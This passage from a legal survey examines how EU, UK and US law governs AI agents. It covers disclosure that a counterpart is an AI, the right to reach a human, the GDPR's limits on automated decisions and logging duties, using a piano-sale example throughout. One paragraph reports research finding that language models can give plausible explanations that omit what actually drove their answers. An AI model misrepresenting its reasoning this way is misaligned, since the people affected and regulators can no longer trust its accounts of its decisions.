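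Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain to an authority, but the Act gives complainants no compensation.

### Unfair-practices law in the EU and the UK

Businesses that use agents have their own duties under older law. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits traders from misleading consumers, either by making false statements or by leaving out important information. A practice counts as misleading if it is likely to make the average consumer make a decision about a transaction that they would not otherwise have made. A shop whose sales agent poses as a human therefore breaches the directive if the pretence is likely to change what customers do, and experiments can help show whether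 it is.

The Commission's guidelines confirm that consumer law's information duties apply even when it is obvious that the consumer is dealing with AI. If a service, such as a virtual coaching subscription, consists of AI, the seller may have to disclose this before the consumer signs up, because it is one of the service's main characteristics. Since 2022, EU countries have also had to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to compensation and, where relevant, to a price reduction or the end of the contract.

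The UK Competition and Markets Authority's guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), says that a business is responsible for its AI agent just as it is for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. It also says the business should tell customers about the AI if knowing about it might affect their decisions. A chatbot that only gives opening hours might therefore need no label in the UK, but in the EU its provider would have to build one in.

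RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance is not legally binding. But the statute behind it, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, allows the CMA to fine businesses without first going to court. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) reports that the CMA considers that these powers cover an agent's conduct in the same way as a human's. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide turnover, and the business may also have to compensate affected consumers.

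The CMA doesn't give customers a general right to reach a person, but businesses must not make it hard for customers to use the rights they have. If a customer tries to cancel a contract and the chatbot answers every request with another question, the business could be breaking the law. The CMA also advises having someone with appropriate experience regularly review what an agent tells customers about refunds.

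Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, as amended in 2019, traders who sell at a distance must also tell consumers, before they enter the contract, if the price was personalised by automated decision-making. If a shop's agent charges a customer more because it infers from their browsing history that they will pay, the shop has to disclose that the price is personalised, but not how it set the price or what others pay. The rule doesn't cover prices that merely follow demand, such as a hotel room that costs more for everybody in August.

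The UK had left the EU before this amendment took effect and did not adopt it, so a British customer would have to argue that the business misled them by not disclosing how it set the price. Since 2025, New York has required a blunter notice, in which businesses must state that an algorithm set the price using the customer's personal data.

### American rules on bots and artificial voices

No federal statute requires AI agents in general to identify themselves as AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, instead relies on the ban on deceptive practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. Consumers can't sue under Section 5, but they can sue under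 many state laws against deception.

California has had a law specifically on bots since 2019, but it is narrow. According to *Customer service chatbots* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a later bill, the law applies only if someone uses a bot with the intent to mislead another person about the bot's artificial identity. They must do this to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication, and with the aim of encouraging a sale or influencing a vote.

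Suppose a company lets customers believe that "Emma" is a human sales assistant, and everything Emma tells them about the products is true. The company has deceived them about Emma but arguably not about the content of her messages, so it may not have broken the law. The law also might not cover an account that Ben and his agent share, because it defines a "bot" as an account whose actions are all, or substantially all, automated.

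A 2025 California bill, AB 410, would have removed the intent test. It would have required bots to identify themselves before interacting with anyone and to answer truthfully when asked what they were, but it stalled in a Senate committee. Other states have passed laws that don't depend on intent. Utah's 2024 law requires a business in a consumer transaction to tell customers that its generative AI is not human if they clearly ask. Maine's 2025 law prohibits businesses from using a chatbot in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless they give clear notice.

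Telephone calls have stricter rules. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that this includes AI-generated voices. Callers generally need the recipient's prior consent, and the message must begin by identifying who is responsible for the call. The recipient can sue for $500 per violation, or up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful.

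This is the closest American counterpart to the Commission's request that agents name their principals, and it lets the person affected sue for money. However, the 2024 ruling doesn't by itself require callers to say that the voice is artificial. Since a 2025 Supreme Court decision, courts hearing these lawsuits no longer have to accept the FCC's reading of the Act, though they may still agree with it.

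### Getting past the machine

Directive 2023/2673 gives consumers a right to reach a person when they buy financial services at a distance, such as online insurance. EU countries have had to apply it since 19 June 2026. If the trader uses online tools such as chatbots or automated advice, consumers can request and obtain human intervention before the contract is made, and in justified cases afterwards. This right is for getting an explanation of the product. The right to have a person reconsider an automated decision, such as a loan refusal, comes mainly from data protection law.

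California's AB 1609 covers customer service much more broadly. Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur introduced it in January 2026, and the Communications Workers of America, a union whose members had jobs at stake, sponsored it. The governor signed it on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The Judiciary Committee's analysis opens by saying that chatbots are everywhere "and everybody hates them", but its evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. In one survey of 594 consumers, 81% said they would rather wait a minute or more for a person than deal with an AI assistant immediately. A minute is a short wait, and only 28% of that group would have waited more than five. The 81% figure also comes from a company executive's article.

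GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the bill's final text. The bill applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally, and it protects people whose account address is in California. These businesses must not present a customer service chatbot as human. They must also disclose that it is a chatbot if a reasonable person is likely to be misled, even if the business did not intend to mislead anyone.

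Customers must have a simple way to ask for a human during business hours. The business must then make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or give them an appointment within one business day. Requests by email, web form or voicemail are exempt from the 15-minute limit.

The legislature first considered a much tougher bill. In April, the California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a letter for a coalition of business groups, objected to nearly every part of the March version. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) also called the time limits too rigid. By September, legislators had changed most of what these critics disliked.

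| Subject | March version, as the Chamber described it | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | No hold of five minutes, and no more than ten minutes on hold in total | A good-faith effort to meet the 15-minute or appointment rule; once connected, holds of at most 15 minutes each and an hour in total |
| Hours | 8 am to 6 pm daily | The business's own customer service hours, including ten hours a day over five days or eight hours over seven |
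| Telephone service | Apparently compulsory, even for online businesses | Not compulsory for businesses that have none on 1 January 2027, if customers can promptly reach a person another way |
| Free services | Covered | Not covered |
| Outages | Excused, but possibly only if they threatened public safety | Excused, along with power shutoffs and other events beyond the business's control |
| Penalties | $10,000 per violation, for a pattern or practice of violations | Up to $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later one |

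Some of the objections were persuasive. The Chamber gave the example of a caller who claims to be the executor of a dead customer and wants to transfer a pension. Checking the caller's identity and authority takes time, and an employee who must not keep anyone on hold for ten minutes might skip a step and send the money to a fraudster. Under the final law, the employee can take longer, and the business can book an appointment for a complicated case. The Chamber also predicted failed businesses and layoffs, but it gave no estimate of the cost.

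In a second letter in June, the California Chamber of Commerce asked for a first fine of at most $2,500, and only after a warning and a chance to fix the problem. It also wanted fines to depend on systemic or repeated failures, and the right to a human to begin only once the chatbot had failed to help. The legislature adopted none of this, so a customer may ask for a person at the outset. It did adopt the Chamber's proposal to decide who counts as a Californian by their account address. This rule is easy to administer, but it leaves the position of prospective customers unclear, because the law's definition of customer service includes them and they may not have an account.

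The June letter also asked whether the 15-minute rule requires connecting the customer to any live representative or to one who can resolve the issue. The final text defines a "customer service agent" as a natural person who provides customer service or support for the business, and it doesn't require that person to have any power to resolve the issue. A business could apparently comply with AB 1609 by connecting a customer within 15 minutes to someone who can only repeat the chatbot's answer, which would leave the customer no way to contest it.

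Customers also can't enforce the law themselves, because only public prosecutors can bring a case. A business is protected if it uses commercially reasonable standards "designed and intended to achieve compliance". By contrast, a California law on companion chatbots, which simulate human relationships, lets users harmed by a violation seek at least $1,000 per violation, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*. That law has been in force since January 2026.

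AB 1609 exempts hospitals' communications about care or billing, consumer reporting agencies, and certain telephone and water services that comply with the state utility regulator's rules. For hospitals and reporting agencies, the exemption covers both the duty to disclose the chatbot and the duty to provide a human. Some of the people who most need to reach a person, such as a patient disputing a bill, therefore have to rely on other laws.

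### The piano sale with a private buyer and with a dealer

Suppose first that Ben is a private buyer and that the sale took place in the EU after 2 August 2026. The company that sells his assistant should have designed it to tell Ana, in its first message, that it was an AI agent acting for Ben. Because it didn't tell her, she can complain to the authority, which may fine the company. Complaining doesn't get her the €150, but an earlier notice might have, because she could have asked Ben to confirm the price before she turned away the other buyers. Consumer law doesn't help her, since neither of them is a trader.

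If Ben is a dealer, Article 50(1) still binds only the company that built the agent. Ben now counts as a trader under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, but the directive covers practices connected with promoting, selling or supplying products to consumers, and he is buying from one. It might apply if he also supplied Ana with something, such as a valuation of the piano. The rule on personalised prices has the same gap, so it would not require Ben to tell Ana that his agent had based its offer on signs that she needed money quickly.

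Ana would do better in the UK, where unfair-practices law also covers traders who buy from consumers. Under the CMA's guidance, Ben should have told her about the agent if knowing about it might have affected her decision. Knowing probably would have, since she turned buyers away because of the messages. American law can also protect consumers who sell. In 2022 the FTC took action against Opendoor, a company that buys homes online, for misleading homeowners about how much they would make by selling to it.

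If the sale is reversed and Ben, the dealer, uses an agent to sell Ana a piano online, EU consumer law applies in full. Ben must tell her who he is and whether he has personalised the price, and she can normally withdraw from the contract within 14 days. If his agent pretends to be a music student clearing out a flat, Ben also breaks the directive's outright ban on traders posing as private individuals. Ana would have none of these rights if Ben were in fact a private seller.

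Some of the American rules would apply to Ben whether or not he is a dealer. California's 2019 law covers any person who uses a bot, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove an intent to deceive if Ben only wanted to save time. The rules on artificial voices could matter more if his agent had telephoned Ana without her consent. AB 1609 would not apply to him unless his dealership had more than $500 million in revenue. If a large marketplace hosted the sale, AB 1609 could help Ana reach a person there, but only if she lived in California and paid for the marketplace's services, so a free listing would not give her this right.

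## Automated-decision rules: reasons, human review and the right to contest

A customer who reaches a person under California's AB 1609 may find that the person can only repeat the chatbot's answer. Rules on automated decisions can go further, entitling someone who is refused a loan or a job to the reasons and to a review by a human who can change the result. These rules cover fewer people, because most apply only to decisions with serious consequences, and several apply only if no human took a meaningful part in the decision.

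### Credit refusals in America and a French law of 1978

American law required lenders to explain their decisions long before they used AI. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a lender, insurer or employer that turns someone down because of a credit bureau's report must tell them so and name the bureau. The person can then obtain the report and dispute mistakes in it.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as Congress amended it in 1976, adds a right to reasons. A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. Applicants who are refused can obtain the specific main reasons, such as too little income or too short a credit history. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender cannot just say that the applicant missed the qualifying score.

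Lawyers call these messages adverse-action notices. The duty to send them is the same whether a loan officer, a formula or an AI agent made the decision, so a lender can't avoid it by claiming that a human was involved. But neither Act gives the applicant a right to a second decision. Someone who finds a stranger's debt in their credit file can have it removed, but must then persuade the lender to reconsider the application.

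*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces Europe's limits on automated decisions to France's data protection law of 6 January 1978, which barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour solely by automated processing. The law also let people learn and contest the reasoning behind automated results used against them. An EU directive of 1995 created a general right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. Since May 2018, this right has been in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

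### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision about a person that is "based solely on automated processing" and has a legal effect on them or affects them "similarly significantly". Cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. Recital 71 gives recruitment without any human intervention and the automatic refusal of online credit as examples of similarly significant effects. Recitals are explanatory passages at the start of an EU law and are not binding by themselves.

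In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities, meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, published guidelines on what these terms mean. In their view, an effect can be significant if it seriously changes someone's circumstances or choices, lasts a long time, or excludes them from something. Human involvement has to be meaningful, so a token review does not take a decision outside Article 22.

A company may still make such a decision in three cases: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

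Under the guidelines, the human reviewer should have the authority and ability to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data, including anything the person affected adds.

Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right that people have to invoke. If people had to invoke it, a company could automate every refusal and wait for objections. Under a prohibition, the company needs one of the three exceptions before it starts. The Working Party read Article 22 as a prohibition, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice agreed.

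### When a score is the decision

That ruling, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), concerned Germany's best-known credit bureau. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, identified in the judgment as OQ, after SCHUFA gave the applicant a poor score. When OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the bureau gave the score and a general outline of the method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA also argued that lenders, not the bureau, made the decisions. The local data protection authority declined to act, and OQ went to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether a score could itself be an automated decision.

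The Court of Justice answered that it can, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the Wiesbaden court, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice reasoned that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap in protection. The bureau knew how it had calculated the score but wouldn't have to give OQ an explanation, while the lender would have to give one without having the information to do so.

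The ruling matters for agents because one company's agent often relies on another company's output. For example, a vendor's agent might score job applicants from 0 to 100, and an employer's staff might reject nearly everyone below 60. The score could then count as the decision, even though a human sends every rejection. It is less clear which company would be responsible for it. SCHUFA kept its own files and scored people for many clients. If a vendor instead handles applications only on the employer's instructions, the employer would probably be responsible.

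### What explanation a person can demand

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people the right to obtain, on request, "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Scholars argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. Goodman and Flaxman wrote in a paper first circulated in 2016 that the GDPR would create one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 that it did not. They pointed out that recital 71 mentions an explanation of the decision reached, but legislators left this out of the binding Article 22. They read Article 15(1)(h) as covering how a system works in general, not why it refused a particular person. Selbst and Powles answered the same year that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision.

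Under the narrower reading, a refused applicant might receive a sentence such as "we consider income, payment history and address". The broader reading could entitle them to learn that two missed payments in March had put them below the threshold, which they can check and dispute.

The Court of Justice addressed the question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found CK's credit insufficient. The Austrian authorities ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, but CK received too little information to understand it. The dispute reached a court in Vienna, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

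The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so the company can't simply hand over a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation. It may be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result, for instance that CK would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill. Wachter and Mittelstadt, with Chris Russell, had proposed explanations of this kind after their article denying the right.

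A company also can't withhold the information simply by calling it a trade secret. It must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's. The Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would reveal a business secret. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

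The ruling therefore settled the main dispute in favour of a right to an explanation, including of the result in a person's own case. But people have to ask for it, and the ruling covers only automated decisions as defined in Article 22. A company whose employees genuinely make the decisions does not have to provide this explanation.

It is also unclear how a company should explain a decision made by a language model. A credit formula gives the same score for the same data, so the company can change one entry and see what happens. An AI agent may give different answers to the same application, so changing an entry and running it once more would prove little. Asking the agent for its reasons is also unreliable. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that models can write plausible reasoning that omits what drove the answer. Such an explanation would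 not reliably describe the principles "actually applied". A company would be safer giving its agent written criteria and recording which one led to each refusal.

### Refunds, prices and abandoned negotiations

Most of what a customer-service or shopping agent does probably falls outside Article 22, because the effect on the other person is too small. Refusing someone a €30 refund for a pair of shoes affects them far less than refusing them a loan. But refusing to return €2,400 for a cancelled holiday could be significant, especially for someone who needs the money for rent.

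A customer could also argue that a refused refund has a legal effect, whatever the amount. The company would reply that the customer still has a right to the money and can enforce it in court. But a person wrongly refused a social benefit also keeps an enforceable right to it, and the Working Party's guidelines treat that refusal as a legal effect. The customer's argument is reasonable, but the Court of Justice has not ruled on it. *Dun & Bradstreet* involved a contract that cost only €10 a month, but it is of limited help because the question was what the company had to explain, not whether the refusal was significant.

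The guidelines suggest that a price based on personal data may have a significant effect if it is high enough to effectively bar someone from a product or service. An AI agent that quotes one driver five times the usual insurance premium might come under Article 22, but one that adds €4 to the price of a kettle would not.

Ending a negotiation will rarely qualify. If Ben's agent had stopped answering Ana, she would have lost one possible buyer for her piano. The GDPR doesn't apply to Ben's purely personal activities, and even if he were a dealer, she could sell to someone else. She would have a better case if she made her living selling instruments on a marketplace and its agent closed her account on suspicion of fraud.

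Small decisions can also lead to larger ones. An agent that refuses a refund might label the customer a "serial returner", and other shops that receive the label might then turn the customer away. Under *SCHUFA*, the label itself could count as an automated decision if those shops rely on it heavily and being turned away affects the customer seriously enough. To contest the label, the customer would first have to discover that it exists.

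### Does an employee's approval make the decision human?

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers automatically. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers it flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently blocked those whose ratings stayed low, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the system. Article 22 applied because no human took part in the decisions and blocked drivers could not earn money through Uber, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French authority that received the drivers' complaint.

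Uber has appealed. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber told Reuters its policies include human reviews and chances to dispute decisions. But the Dutch authority's deputy chair said that a human should have reviewed the decisions before they took effect, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). A driver who wins a dispute after two weeks has still lost two weeks' income. The fine came six years after the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers in 2020. None of the money goes to the drivers, who would have to claim compensation separately.

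In an earlier case, decided by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in 2023, Uber had deactivated drivers for alleged fraud after what it described as a review by its staff. The court found this review insufficient and little more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown enough about what those employees knew and did.

The same reasoning would apply to a shop whose agent drafts 400 refusals a day for one employee to approve. In an eight-hour shift without breaks, the employee has 72 seconds for each. That might be enough time to compare an order date with the return deadline, but it would not be enough to judge whether a washing machine was already faulty on delivery, particularly if the employee sees only the agent's summary and an "approve" button.

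To identify token reviews, regulators could check whether reviewers open the underlying documents, whether they can overrule the agent without a manager's permission, and whether they catch errors planted as a test. These checks would be more informative than the approval rate alone, since an employee may accept 99% of an agent's proposals because 99% of them are right. The company holds the evidence for these checks, and the GDPR makes it responsible for demonstrating that it complies.

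When a human reviewer genuinely makes the decision, Article 22 of the GDPR no longer applies, and the person affected loses the right under it to contest the outcome. Someone turned down by a careful but mistaken employee may therefore have fewer rights under the GDPR than someone turned down by a machine.

The EU's Platform Work Directive removes this problem for drivers and couriers. It requires a human to decide whether to suspend or terminate an account and entitles the worker to written reasons and a review afterwards. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

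### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws. The proposed text replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that companies may make them under the existing exceptions. It also allowed an automated decision to count as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

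The change to the contract exception would matter more in practice. A human can make almost any decision about a loan or a refund, so a strict necessity test leaves companies little room to automate. Under the Commission's text, an online lender could let an agent refuse applications without showing that its employees couldn't make those decisions. Applicants would keep the right to human intervention, but they would have to ask for it after the refusal.

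The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, deleted the proposal in its first draft in February 2026, a change the digital rights network EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft*. The Council's second draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, brought back a rewritten Article 22 that kept the original "right not to be subject" and all three safeguards. It moved the sentence about human alternatives from the article to recital 38.

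Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, regrets the move because he considers this sentence the Commission's most useful clarification. He also objects to the Council leaving the criteria for Article 22 to the European Data Protection Board, whose interpretations he finds too strict. But a lender could still quote recital 38 in court, since judges use recitals to interpret the articles. The May draft would therefore probably make automation somewhat easier than it is now, though less clearly than the Commission wanted.

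Another part of the package affects explanations, because people obtain them through access requests. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse requests from people who abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A lender might have tried to use this against an applicant gathering evidence for a lawsuit. The Council of the EU instead wanted to require proof of abusive intent.

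Member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. Four days later, Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the European Parliament had received more than 1,000 amendments and had not settled its own position. Negotiations can't begin until Parliament does, as White notes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original wording.

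### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Two provisions of the AI Act cover decisions in which a machine only assists a human. One of them, Article 26(11), requires deployers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III to tell people when those systems make, or help make, decisions about them. Annex III includes AI for screening job applicants, assessing individuals' credit, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding on essential public benefits, but not AI for ordinary refunds or haggling.

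Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right would help an applicant rejected by a recruiter who had read an agent's ranking, even if the recruiter thought carefully before deciding. It does not entitle the applicant to a new decision, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

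Both provisions were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Barczentewicz gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems, and EUbusiness's *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval in June.

The delay clearly covers Article 26(11), which is in the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so on a literal reading people have been able to use it since August. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in the postponed chapter. A company that receives an Article 86 request today could reasonably argue that it has no high-risk system yet. Until a court or authority decides otherwise, rejected applicants would do better to rely on the GDPR where they can.

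### Britain, California and Colorado

Outside the EU, recent laws generally allow automated decisions and concentrate on what the person can do about them.

| Rule | Does it cover decisions in which a human took a meaningful part? | What the affected person can obtain | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 22 and 15(1)(h) | No | Explanation, human intervention, a chance to contest | In force, with changes under negotiation |
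| AI Act, Articles 26(11) and 86 | Yes, for listed high-risk uses | Notice and explanation | Notice postponed to December 2027; explanation uncertain until then |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | No | Information, human intervention, a chance to contest | In force since February 2026 |
| California's regulations | No | Notice, explanation, and an opt-out or human appeal | Duties begin on 1 January 2027 |
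| Colorado's 2026 law | Yes, if the system materially influenced the decision | Notice, explanation, correction of data, human review | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Companies no longer need one of the three exceptions unless the decision involves sensitive data. A British lender can automate loan refusals without showing that this is necessary for a contract, as long as it tells applicants about the decisions and lets them respond, reach a human and contest the outcome. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that means. They could decide whether the hurried employee's involvement counts as meaningful without a new Act of Parliament.

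California's privacy regulator adopted its rules in July 2025. They apply to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of more than about $26 million. They cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, so they don't apply to refused refunds or retail prices. A person can opt out of the automated process, but a business doesn't have to offer this if it provides an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Separate exceptions apply to some hiring and work-allocation tools.

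The Californian rules are also more specific than the GDPR about human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The employee with 72 seconds and an "approve" button would fail at least the requirement to analyse, though an employee who has enough time but always agrees with the agent might meet all three.

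Colorado passed the broadest American law on the subject in 2024, due to take effect in February 2026. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI, and it entitled people to reasons for adverse decisions, a chance to correct their data and an appeal. After objections from industry, the legislature delayed the law to June 2026, then replaced it in May before it took effect. The new law drops the duty of care but keeps most of the rights the old one gave individuals. From January 2027, a rejected tenant in Denver should be able to ask for an explanation and a human review, even if a letting agent made the final choice on an AI system's advice. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new law, so a tenant whose request goes unanswered can't sue under it.

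## Records: what must be kept and what the affected person can obtain

A tenant in Denver who asks why an AI system advised against her can get an accurate answer only if someone kept a record of what the system did. Some laws require companies to keep such records, mainly so that regulators can inspect them. Other laws let people see data about themselves, but only if the company still has it. Because these duties and rights often don't match, a company may hold a complete log that the tenant has no right to read, or it may have deleted one she was entitled to see.

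### The AI Act's logging rules

Article 12 of the AI Act (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*) requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that providers and deployers need for monitoring. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. For an AI recruitment agent, the provider must work out which events are relevant, and Article 12 does not mention what a rejected applicant would need to dispute the result.

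Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*), and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). Each has to keep only the logs it controls, for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months is short compared with the time people have to sue, which in England, for example, is normally six years for breach of contract.

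None of this applies yet, because the logging requirements were postponed along with the other high-risk rules. Under the amending regulation of 8 July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, they apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Systems already in use by then are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A recruitment agent that an employer starts using in November 2027 could therefore run for years without these logs. Developers often replace the model inside an agent, but it is unclear whether that alone would count as a significant change.

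Many agents will not have to comply, because ordinary refunds and haggling are not on the Annex III list of high-risk uses. Nannini and colleagues treat a customer-service agent as high-risk only if it feeds into decisions such as credit or insurance.

The AI Act also gives the logs to officials, not to the people they concern. A competent authority can obtain a provider's logs by making a reasoned request under Article 21(2), as set out on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority. A rejected applicant has only the right to an explanation under Article 86 and would have to persuade one of these authorities to look at the log.

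A log may still not show why a decision went wrong. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs mainly record technical events, such as inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, whereas many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. For example, a log might show that an agent scored an applicant 41 out of 100 and that an employee clicked "reject" nine seconds later, but not whether the employee had opened the CV or was allowed to disagree with the score.

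American record-keeping rules usually depend on the type of decision, regardless of the software used. Regulation B requires lenders to keep consumer credit applications and the information used to evaluate them for 25 months after notifying the applicant. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. Both requirements already apply, and both periods are longer than the AI Act's minimum.

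### Notice and access under the GDPR

The GDPR covers far more agents than the AI Act's logging rules do, because it applies whenever an organisation processes personal data. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* summarises the Spanish regulator's position that an agent is a technical means of processing data, so the organisation that deploys it and decides its purposes remains responsible. In January 2026 the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, also said that organisations remain responsible for the agents they use, and warned that the complexity of these systems could make it harder for people to exercise their rights.

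Article 14 requires an organisation that obtains personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned to notify that person. The notice must include the organisation's identity and contact details, its purposes, the kinds of data and their source. The organisation normally has a month at most to give notice, but if it uses the data to contact the person, it must do so no later than the first message. A company whose sales agent finds a violin teacher's address online and emails her must therefore tell her who is responsible and where it got the address.

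Companies can easily overlook people whose details an agent comes across during a task. The law firm Freshfields gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to reschedule every client meeting affected by a new travel policy. The agent may search calendars and other systems and write to dozens of people, without a human making a decision at any step. The company doesn't have to repeat information that a client already has, but it may owe a notice to someone whose details the agent found in another person's calendar.

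There is an exception if informing people individually would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* reports that, even then, companies collecting data to train AI must publish a detailed privacy notice. The exception should rarely apply to an agent that is already writing to the person, since adding the notice takes little effort. It more plausibly applies to people whose names only appear in documents the agent reads.

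Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation whether it holds data about them and obtain a copy, normally free and within a month. They can also learn where the data came from, who received it and how long the organisation will keep it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that the copy must reproduce the data faithfully and intelligibly, which can require extracts from documents or databases. In another case that year, a customer of the Finnish bank Pankki S wanted to know who had looked at his data. The Court held that he could have the dates and purposes of the consultations, but generally not the employees' names.

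The same reasoning should cover an agent's lookups. The Spanish regulator AEPD's guidance, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), notes that an agent's logs contain information about both its users and the people whose data it processes. Organisations must therefore set up an agent's logs and memory so that people can exercise their rights. The AEPD adds that a duly justified access request could cover prompts.

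Suppose Ben is a dealer and Ana sends him an access request. She should receive her messages and any notes the agent made about her, such as "moving house, will probably accept less". She might not receive the €600 limit. If Ben told the agent to "pay at most €600 for an upright piano" before it found her listing, the instruction concerns his budget and is probably not her personal data. "Offer Ana no more than €600" relates to her more directly, so she would have a better claim to see it. But Article 15 also protects the rights of others, and Ben could object that disclosing the instruction would reveal his bargaining position.

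The United States has no general federal equivalent. California residents have a right to see the personal information that larger businesses hold about them, but a dealer with one van would probably fall below the law's thresholds.

### When the agent belongs to a private person

If Ben is buying the piano for his living room, he probably owes Ana neither a notice nor a copy, because the GDPR does not apply to a person's purely personal or household activities. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *What is the household exemption?* explains that the exemption ends if the person uses the data in connection with a professional or commercial activity or makes it public. Ben would lose the exemption if he resold pianos for profit or posted Ana's messages online.

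The exemption made sense for address books and diaries. It fits less well when an assistant contacts 300 sellers in an evening and keeps notes on how desperate each one seems, though the purpose can still be entirely personal. Regulators have not resolved this. The AEPD excludes domestic use of agents from its guidance but acknowledges that such use may raise compliance issues.

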